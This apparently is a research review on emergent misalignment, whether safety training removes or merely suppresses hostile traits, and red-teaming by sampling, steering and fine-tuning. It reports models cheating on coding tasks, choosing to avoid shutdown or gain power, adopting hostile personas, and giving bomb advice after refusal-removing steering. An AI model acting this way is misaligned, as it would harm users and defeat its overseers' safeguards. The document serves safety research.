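A wrong answer to a school mathematics problem hurts nobody, whereas bad advice and insecure code could, so it is a useful test of what the model infers from its training. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport and then make them more wrong. They sorted the answers into five groups by how wrong they were and trained a copy of Qwen 3.6 27B on each group.

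The less likely the original model rated the training answers to be true, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning. In mathematics, the rate of misalignment rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The model's general abilities declined little. It had learned to give answers that it still represented as false, since it answered wrongly when asked but still assigned more probability to the right answers in multiple-choice tests.

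Very wrong answers are also very strange, and strangeness alone might cause some misalignment, since Gupta and colleagues' harmless datasets did. A second experiment partly addresses this problem by training models on false outcomes for 12 recent news events, using two versions of the training answers for each. In one version, the answers came from a model that had only been instructed to assert the false outcome. In the other, the answers described a coherent world in which the outcome was true. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

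Across the events, models trained to deny the true outcome were more misaligned the more strongly they still represented it. For the version without a supporting story, the correlation was 0.96 after excluding one event that did not fit.

The selection view offers a natural explanation. An honest assistant can repeat a falsehood it believes, but only a dishonest one would keep asserting something it knows is false. Training on answers the model knows are false therefore favours a dishonest character, much as training on unexplained insecure code favours a malicious one. But the two versions also differed in wording, so belief may not be the only cause.

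The persona vectors fit this explanation less well. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset activated vectors for eight traits, including evil and dishonesty. Both versions activated the dishonesty and manipulativeness vectors more than true statements did. They did so about equally, even though one version caused more misalignment. The vectors seem to respond to a text being false, but not to what a model will infer from having to assert it.

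### Whether fine-tuning wakes a character or makes one

The best evidence that narrow fine-tuning activates a character the model already has comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. In that study, Qwen 2.5 14B read the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subject areas. These sets overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would, and all of them existed before any harmful training.

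Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so broad misalignment may have disappeared only because the model hadn't learned the behaviour that leads to it. The result also comes from a single model.

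The traits that appear after narrow fine-tuning vary with the training data, and so does the model's description of itself. If fine-tuning simply brought out a dormant character, that character's traits should appear together. Training only the later layers can keep recklessness closer to the subject where the model learned it. Costa and Vicente found that training on insecure code damages role-play, which also suggests that training does more than swap one intact character for another.

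Betley and colleagues trained versions of a Qwen coding model on either insecure or secure code and tested them every ten training steps. The versions began to diverge after about 40 steps, and the one trained on insecure code then became steadily more likely to give misaligned answers. Fine-tuning could have produced this curve either by slowly building a new character or by gradually making a dormant one more likely to appear.

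On balance, fine-tuning seems to build a new character from traits the model already represents, such as malice, recklessness and dishonesty. The model also represents which of these traits tend to go together in people. The training examples determine which traits the Assistant takes on and how far they spread. The traits can fairly be described as "waking", but there is little evidence that any of these models contained the finished character before fine-tuning.

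The effect also doesn't depend on safety training having hidden such a character. Betley and colleagues trained a base model, which had no post-training, on the same insecure code. The resulting model answered everything with code, so they placed their questions inside a programming task and discarded answers whose only fault was a security hole. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did in the same format. The exact rates are uncertain because malicious answers can be hard to tell from malicious code, but a base model trained on secure code showed far less misalignment.

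## Whether safety training removes bad behaviour or suppresses it

If a few thousand bad examples can make a well-behaved model hostile, its safety training may have hidden the hostile traits without removing them. The same doubt applies to any later training meant to repair a misaligned model.

### A test for removal

A behaviour is suppressed if a small push restores it, such as a change of prompt, a steering vector or a little fine-tuning. It is removed if restoring it costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. Let $C$ be the amount of training needed to bring the behaviour to some chosen level. The comparison is then a ratio,

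$$R = \frac{C_{\text{treated model}}}{C_{\text{model that never had it}}}$$

which is near 0 for suppression and near 1 for removal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 bad examples make a safety-trained model hostile. If a model that had never been hostile needs 5,000, $R$ is 0.02 and the safety training only suppressed the hostility. If it also needs 100, $R$ is 1. Cheap restoration therefore proves little without the comparison, because some behaviours are cheap to teach to any model.

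A behaviour that never appears in tests could be either suppressed or removed. If 800 answers contain no misaligned ones, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%. More answers would lower that limit, but only for the kinds of question in the test. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a certain subject, a test without such prompts will miss the behaviour, however many answers it collects. In the models that never broke the insider-trading rule at any temperature, the behaviour could be either suppressed or removed.

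*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made this kind of comparison for medical knowledge, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers pre-trained models with up to about a billion parameters on web text without its most medical documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose some of its knowledge, raised this only to 150,000. Interrupting pre-training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text instead raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone.

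So $R$ can be well above 1, because training can make something harder for a model to learn than it is for a model that has seen little of it. The filtered model is an imperfect reference, though, since some medicine remained in its training text. A good reference is even harder to find for character, because ordinary pre-training text is full of cruel and dishonest people, and so every large model has learned about such traits.

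### Misalignment that depends on context

The best evidence for suppression comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which tested several ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment. Each made models look aligned on the usual questions, but the models could still show conditional misalignment, meaning that they gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

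One approach is to dilute the bad data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations, then asked the eight standard questions about unrelated subjects. They repeated the questions with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to format answers like code. They also made a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, and rewrote the standard questions to mention fishing or the sea. In a separate experiment, they trained the models on insecure code and then on good conversations. Finally, they retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class.

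| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
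| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data did little about the conditional problem, lowering GPT-4o's rate of bad behaviour under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points. When the prompt had the right form, the bad behaviour also included harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues had seen a hint of this inside GPT-4o. Their toxic persona feature was already more active after training on data that was only 5% bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

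Later training on good conversations worked much better. The remaining 0.41% is about a sixtieth of the rate for the 90% mixture under the same prompt, so most of the conditional misalignment had gone too. That remainder could still matter in a model with millions of users, and a different prompt might bring out more. But the mixture results are much stronger evidence that later training only hides misalignment.

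The mixture results also bear on whether the model became generally hostile in the first place. A model can fit mixed data by learning to behave badly around code and well in conversation. If it did, the good data narrowed what the model learned, and there was no general hostility to suppress.

When the insecure code was requested for a class, GPT-4.1 still had a misalignment rate of 7.1%, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o with the same kind of prompt. The GPT-4.1 result weakens the original experiment's evidence that an innocent reason for writing insecure code prevents misalignment.

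### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses a similar idea. The trainer adds an instruction requesting or permitting the bad behaviour to every bad example, then leaves it out when people use the model. With the instruction present, the bad answers are no longer evidence of a bad character, so training on them should change the model's general behaviour less.

Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the data that had made GPT-4.1 call itself Hitler. Without inoculation, the models gave that name 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the biographical training examples. With inoculation and no system prompt, seven of ten models gave it in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the models gave the name nearly every time. Some also did so under an instruction that meant the opposite, or one that shared only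 a few words with it. For a second inoculation prompt with different wording, only very similar prompts brought the name back. This makes it hard to predict which prompts a tester would need to try.

Models gave misaligned answers less often when their training was closer to commercial practice. In one experiment, models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. Under that same prompt, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Written reasoning also helped. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on another model's answers with their reasoning included, 6.3% after training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted, and 18.4% after training on answers that the other model had written without reasoning. The reasoning probably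 helps because in it the other model explains that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game.

Dubiński and colleagues also discuss work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting cut the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models. Ordinary safety training removed the cheating models' misalignment in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. This is probably the most realistic example of suppression, because nobody designed the data to tie the bad behaviour to one context.

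### Harmful answers from earlier layers

An older argument for suppression is based on what happens inside a model when it refuses. In *Who's asking?*, a Google study, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) looked for harmful answers in the earlier layers of Llama 2 13B, a chat model with 40 layers. They produced the first token of an answer by sending the activation from an earlier layer to the end of the network, skipping the layers between. The model then continued its answer from that token.

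The researchers used 100 requests, most of them harmful but worded to seem less so. A judge model counted a request as answered if the model began to answer it or showed willingness to. Under normal conditions, the model answered 39% of the requests by this measure. Decoding from the best single layer gave 40%, but 55% of the requests were answered from at least one of the layers they tried. The researchers concluded that safety training adds safeguards at particular layers and leaves the harmful capability in place.

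These figures only modestly support the conclusion, though it may be right. Trying many layers gives the model many chances to respond, much as drawing many samples does, and the best single layer hardly improved on the normal rate. The method also changes only how the first token is chosen. It may work by keeping the model from opening with its usual refusal, after which shallow safety training would do little to stop it. If so, the whole network generated the rest of the harmful answer in the usual way, and no early layer already contained it.

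A steering experiment in the same study is more convincing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a vector that made the model represent its user as unselfish. This raised the response rate to 52%, compared with about 42% when they steered directly against refusal. When the researchers had the model describe the requests from its altered activations, it described innocent motives for them, such as wanting material for a thought experiment. The model could evidently produce answers it normally withheld, and whether it did so depended partly on how it represented the user. The researchers made only a preliminary check of their findings in a second model, Gemma 7B, and both models are now old.

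### A map of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues looked for suppressed behaviour more systematically. They tested 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, covering general personality, how a clinician talks to patients, primary-school teaching and work as an agent. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then with increasing amounts of the matching persona vector.

The researchers called a trait natural if its score began at 70 or more and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. They called a trait steerable if its score began below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. They called a trait intractable if its score began below 70 and steering barely raised it, or if they could not make a usable vector.

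| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29 | 18 | 6, including "evil" |

All nine traits of a good agent were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on traits that developers try to avoid, such as exaggeration, hallucination and flattery. These traits fit the definition of suppressed behaviour, because a steering vector brings them out without any further training. The study had no copies of the models from before safety training, so it is less clear that this training suppressed them.

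Safety training seems more likely to have removed the intractable traits, but "evil" shows that this label can mislead. GPT-OSS would not write the examples for an evil vector, so Zeng and colleagues took one from a public version fine-tuned to put finishing tasks ahead of honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to a peak of about 62. The standard deviation was 44, so the average probably combines very evil answers with harmless ones.

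In some of the harmless answers, the model wrote in its reasoning that the reply was becoming harmful, then returned to its safety rules. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. The researchers added the vector at every step, so this reasoning persisted under steering strong enough to change many other answers.

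Zeng and colleagues did not compare the evil vector with random vectors of the same size or with vectors computed from shuffled labels, so some of the evil score might come from disturbing the model in general. They also did not systematically steer against traits, so we don't know how hard the model's natural traits are to suppress. In addition, GPT-OSS scored its own answers. A fair test of whether safety training removes bad behaviour would also count the fine-tuning needed to produce the version of the model the vector came from.

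### Repairing a misaligned model

Good data easily reverses emergent misalignment, which is evidence that training can change a model's character. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 120 secure examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* tested 12 kinds of corrective data against 12 sources of misalignment in Qwen 2.5 14B. Most of the corrective data worked whatever had caused the misalignment, and results were similar in two other open models.

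If 120 good examples bring the Assistant back, then training on insecure code probably suppressed the Assistant without removing it. But the repair does not show whether the good examples removed the hostile traits or only suppressed them.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that retraining on good data only suppressed the bad behaviour. On a wider set of questions, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original levels after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that good data from another field mainly stops the misalignment from spreading, while good data from the same field does more to reverse the original training.

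A direct test would make a repaired model misaligned again and compare how much data that takes with how much it took the first time. Rao and colleagues ran a similar test by training Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples repaired the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This apparent resistance came largely from the length of the safe answers, which were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the repaired model became misaligned again.

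Blocking misalignment while it is forming has a similar limit. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that constraining a set of internal features during fine-tuning worked against emergent misalignment for one pass through the training data, but that misalignment eventually returned with longer training.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, which describes a much more ambitious attempt to change a model's character. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult, realistic conversations and rewarded its replies for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

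The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and good behaviour, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement also spread from one subject to others, as emergent misalignment does. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the model only on conversations about health, it improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests for cheating on coding tasks.

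The reward, rather than the conversations themselves, seems to have caused this. Another model trained on the same conversations, but with a reward for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. More frequent refusal explains only part of the gain. On the safety tests, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the baseline 13.2%. Where neither refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

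The trained model was also harder to push towards bad behaviour than the baseline. When the researchers told both models to act as a medical adviser who gives poor guidance, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the trained model had not simply learned to ignore instructions about its character.

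Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after rewarding beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

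The trained model learned to give bad health advice almost as well as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. This is some of the best evidence that training can make a good character hard to dislodge. An important weakness is that the comparison model had not been through the reinforcement learning stage. The researchers acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

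The experiment also doesn't rule out conditional misalignment. A model that behaves badly only when a prompt sounds medical would produce much the same results. One could test for this by asking the general questions in a medical setting, as Dubiński and colleagues did with code.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that characters may differ in how deeply training entrenches them. A model might learn a character in pre-training, adopt it superficially after a few steps of fine-tuning, and hold it more firmly after long reinforcement learning. They add that the same process could entrench a bad character.

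Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour may also make that behaviour last. *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 study by Kutasov and colleagues cited by Jagadeesh and colleagues, found that documents explaining why an AI agent should behave well improved Claude's behaviour in new situations more than examples of good behaviour alone did. Some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.

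### Changing the pre-training data

If characters come from pre-training, developers could try to change them at that stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added artificial documents, making up about 1% of the text, that showed AI systems behaving well (for one model) or badly (for the other) in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios in which it chose between a good action and a bad one, such as one that would help it gain power or avoid shutdown.

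The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained without the discussion of AI, 51% for the one trained on the documents about bad AI, and 9% for the one trained on those about good AI. The researchers had based the artificial documents on these same scenarios, but the good documents also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios they had held back. After all four models went through the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the documents about good AI chose the bad action 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%.

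The documents about bad AI had a more complicated effect than Marks and colleagues' summary of the experiment suggests. After post-training, the model that had read them throughout pre-training behaved better than the ordinary one, so keeping bad examples away from a model doesn't necessarily make it behave better. The finished model was worse only when the researchers added such documents late in pre-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

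The benefits of the good documents lasted through later fine-tuning on harmless data, but the documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. The main tests also gave the models only two answers to choose from, and a model may pick the right answer more reliably than it behaves well in a long task.

Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is far more than the 100,000 tokens that undid filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, but the two studies used different models and different measures of recovery.

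Knowledge is probably easier to remove from a model than character. A model can't easily infer a missing technical fact from the rest of its training text, but it can learn about malice from history, novels and arguments on the internet. Even a model trained on no text about evil AI could apply what it learned about evil people to itself.

### Where the two cases conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from testing in different contexts. Wang and colleagues' questions would miss most misalignment that depends on a coding prompt, so their repaired models may have been more misaligned than they looked. Dubiński and colleagues used such a prompt after a much longer repair and found little remaining misalignment. Together, the two studies suggest that a little good data quickly restores normal behaviour in ordinary conversation, but that removing misalignment in the original context takes longer.

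The studies also suggest that some training changes a model more deeply than other training. Ordinary safety training can change little more than the opening words of a model's answers, while safety reasoning can also stop a harmful answer that has already begun. Rewarding beneficial traits seems to change the model's default behaviour across many subjects. Pre-training documents can change what sort of assistant the model predicts an AI will be, even before post-training starts. A model could have a much better default character and still be able to produce a hostile one.

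The studies conflict on whether a better character protects a model from later harmful fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues found substantial protection in OpenAI's models, while Tice and colleagues found none in theirs. Being rewarded for good behaviour may have a stronger effect than reading about it, or the protection may come from long reinforcement learning of any kind. OpenAI's models are also much more capable than the ones Tice and colleagues used. An experiment with a matched baseline could separate the effect of the beneficial traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

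The case for suppression is stronger for refusal and for misalignment tied to a particular context, where a prompt or a steering vector can restore the bad behaviour with almost no effort. There is also good evidence that training can change a model's default character, and some evidence that it can make that character harder to dislodge. None of these studies shows that a hostile character was removed by the standard of the test, which is that restoring it takes as much effort as teaching it from scratch. Complete removal may not be desirable, since a model with no representation of cruelty could not recognise it in a request.

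## How red-teaming can cover sampling, steering and fine-tuning

Red-teamers usually try to make a model misbehave by writing difficult prompts. A model can behave well on all of them and still misbehave when someone samples it thousands of times, steers it or fine-tunes it. The most important test depends on who will have access to the model, because most users can't change its activations or weights.

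### Who can use each lever

Outside developers use a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Companies that release open weights give up control over sampling, steering and fine-tuning.

| Type of access | Sampling settings | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
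| Chat user | Fixed by the provider, but the user can ask again | No | No |
| API developer | Depends on the provider, model and API version | Normally no | No |
| Fine-tuning customer | As for an API developer | Normally no | Yes, on data the provider accepts |
| Holder of open weights | Any | Yes | Yes |
| The model's own developer | Any | Yes | Yes, including on copies from earlier in training |

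Anthropic has recently narrowed access to sampling settings. Its *Claude Platform release notes* list a new API version, released on 21 October 2026, which the company's new software libraries use by default. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026), this version rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k, even to the default value. Claude 4.7 and later models already use only the default settings. Developers can still change the temperature of an older model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, through the previous API version.

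A tester whose request is rejected at least knows that something is wrong. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, instead ignores the three settings for that model, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Someone who tested ten temperatures through OpenRouter could therefore measure the same temperature ten times and conclude that temperature has no effect. To check for this, a tester can send one open-ended question 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at the default. If the answers vary as much in both sets, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

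Sampling remains a risk even without a temperature setting. The standard temperature for these requests is 1.0, where Howard and colleagues found many of the failures they also saw at 2.0, and anyone can ask the same question repeatedly.

People routinely tamper with open models. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. People have downloaded some of them millions of times. A developer who releases weights should therefore expect people to use the model without its refusals.

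### Rare answers and small samples

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 tries. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the rate, here 0.0001. A thousand samples find the behaviour only 9.5% of the time. It takes about 30,000 to find it 95% of the time.

The same formula can be used to estimate how high the rate of harmful answers could be when a tester sees none in $n$ samples. The highest rate $p$ that would still give that result 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, and is close to $3/n$. A thousand clean answers are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 harmful answers a day if the model received a million similar requests a day.

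*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) measured how much harmful behavior small samples miss. It gave five open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, and compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 samples. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen 2.5 7B with few samples, but more after about 1,000 samples per request.

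Mistakes by the judge model could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly labelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag 63% of requests after 10,000 samples even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Such mistakes are unlikely to be the main explanation, because a judge with that error rate would have flagged far more than 17.9% of requests to Olmo. But researchers looking for very rare behaviour should still read the flagged answers themselves.

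Many safety tests use a single temperature and often only one answer per prompt. A result from greedy decoding is weak evidence of how a service will behave when it samples at temperature 1.0, and the effect of temperature varies too much between models to correct for afterwards. A benchmark should at least use the deployed service's settings. If users can change those settings, it should also test the extremes they can reach.

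### Estimating rare behaviour with a steered model

Drawing 30,000 answers to every question is too expensive for a large test. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample from an altered model that misbehaves often, then correct for the alteration. The estimated probability of a harmful answer to a given question is

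$$\hat{Q}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are answers from the altered model, $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 if not, and $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer.

Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. Sampling the original 500 times would most likely have found no harmful answers.

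The altered model has to misbehave often enough to be useful but stay close enough to the original for the corrections to be reliable. Angell and colleagues start by steering the original against its refusal direction and then bring it back towards normal in two ways. One is to mix the two models' predictions at every token:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{steered}} + \alpha\,p$$

Here $\alpha$ is the original model's share of the mixture. The method requires that the mixture can produce every answer the original can, and any $\alpha$ above zero ensures this. The other option is to let the steered model write only the first few tokens and have the original finish the answer. Because the original writes everything after the switch, only the opening affects the correction. If safety training mostly changes the opening words, as Qi and colleagues found, steering only those words should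 produce many harmful answers.

A program chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point using a tenth of the requests. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers report that, across all their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

The agreement is less informative for the rarest answers. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained nothing harmful, and testers need the method most for these requests. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no one could check by ordinary sampling. The method can also miss a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose the original model occasionally insults users and occasionally lies to them, and steering makes only the insults more common. The estimate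 would be right on average across runs, but a typical run would contain no lies and give too low a figure.

Angell and colleagues also measured sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. An answer counted only if the judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the trait was rare. Angell and colleagues did not look for hostility, but the same method could estimate how often an unaltered model gives cruel answers to harmless questions, using a persona vector for cruelty in place of the one for sycophancy.

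This would also partly solve a problem with steering experiments: the content may come from the vector rather than the original model. If a steered model writes something that the original would almost never write, the ratio $p/q$ is tiny and the answer adds almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate therefore describes the original model, and steering only makes it faster to obtain.

### Different wordings of the same request

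Even a precise estimate of how likely one prompt is to produce a harmful answer can be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the worst paraphrase it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore spread it over many wordings instead of sampling one prompt heavily.

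Estimates for many prompts can also be used to predict the worst case after release. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most $\tau$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of prompts exceed the limit, a set of 300 new prompts has a 95% chance of containing at least one that does. The researchers estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But a random split probably put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, so the test was easier than predicting what the public will ask.

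This approach needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend the formula to reasoning models and longer conversations, where rare failures may matter more.

### Steering as a search method

A tester who relies on prompts has to guess which words will trigger a behaviour, while steering lets the tester push the model towards it directly. If a small push makes the model hostile, some unusual prompt may move its activations in the same way. Finding that no small push makes it hostile is stronger evidence of safety than a list of prompts that failed to do so, because many different prompts might have similar effects inside the model.

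This argument has two gaps. Nobody knows how to convert the strength of a push into prompting effort, so "the model resisted a push of strength 4" has no clear meaning for users. The tester also needs to know which direction to push in. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* explains why this is difficult for hidden behaviour. Computing a vector from a difference of means requires examples of the behaviour, which nobody has if the model has never shown it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require such examples, but it may lack the relevant feature. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points don't learn the same features.

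*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) proposes a search that does not require the tester to name the behaviour. It looks for a vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, it solves

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = r}\ \sum_t \big\lVert h_t(v) - h_t(0)\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_t(v)$ is the later activation at token $t$ with the vector added, and $h_t(0)$ is the activation without it. Different random starting points can give different vectors, and a person then reads the answers that each one produces. The idea is that a vector with an unusually large effect for its size probably acts on something that later layers use.

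In the main test, the search found 32 vectors for Qwen 14B Chat from a single request for help making a bomb. Most of them only made the model refuse in different words. Two made it treat the request as part of a fantasy game, and two made it give real advice. With the last two, the model also agreed to help with other weapons in longer conversations. Subtracting one of these two vectors made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoelaces.

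The study reports that random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the refusal. This suggests that the search was useful, though a fair comparison needs as many random vectors as learned ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, random steering made models comply with harmful requests about 4% of the time. At that rate, one or two of 32 random vectors would make a model comply with a given request on average, which is close to the two learned vectors that produced real advice. The models, requests and steering strengths were different, so the search may still have done better than chance. The consistent behaviour over long conversations is better evidence that the vectors affected something general.

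Testers also have to try more than one steering strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that steer towards one task each but towards an unrelated task when added together. He built these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary persona vectors may behave more simply. But a model that passes at one strength may still fail at a lower or higher one, and tests of single traits may not predict the effect of combining them.

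### Prompting and steering find different weaknesses

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested whether prompting and steering identify the same models and personas as dangerous, as they should if steering were just a more efficient form of prompting. They built 25 personas from the five personality traits that psychologists commonly use, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. They gave each persona to a model in three ways: with a short description in the system prompt, with the same description plus five harmless sample conversations, or with steering vectors for the traits. The models then received harmful requests in eight areas, including medicine, privacy and violence. There were 5,568 test conditions across four ordinary chat models. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers.

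| Model | Description | Description and samples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Llama would have looked like the safest of the four models to a tester who used only descriptions, and by far the most dangerous to one who used only steering.

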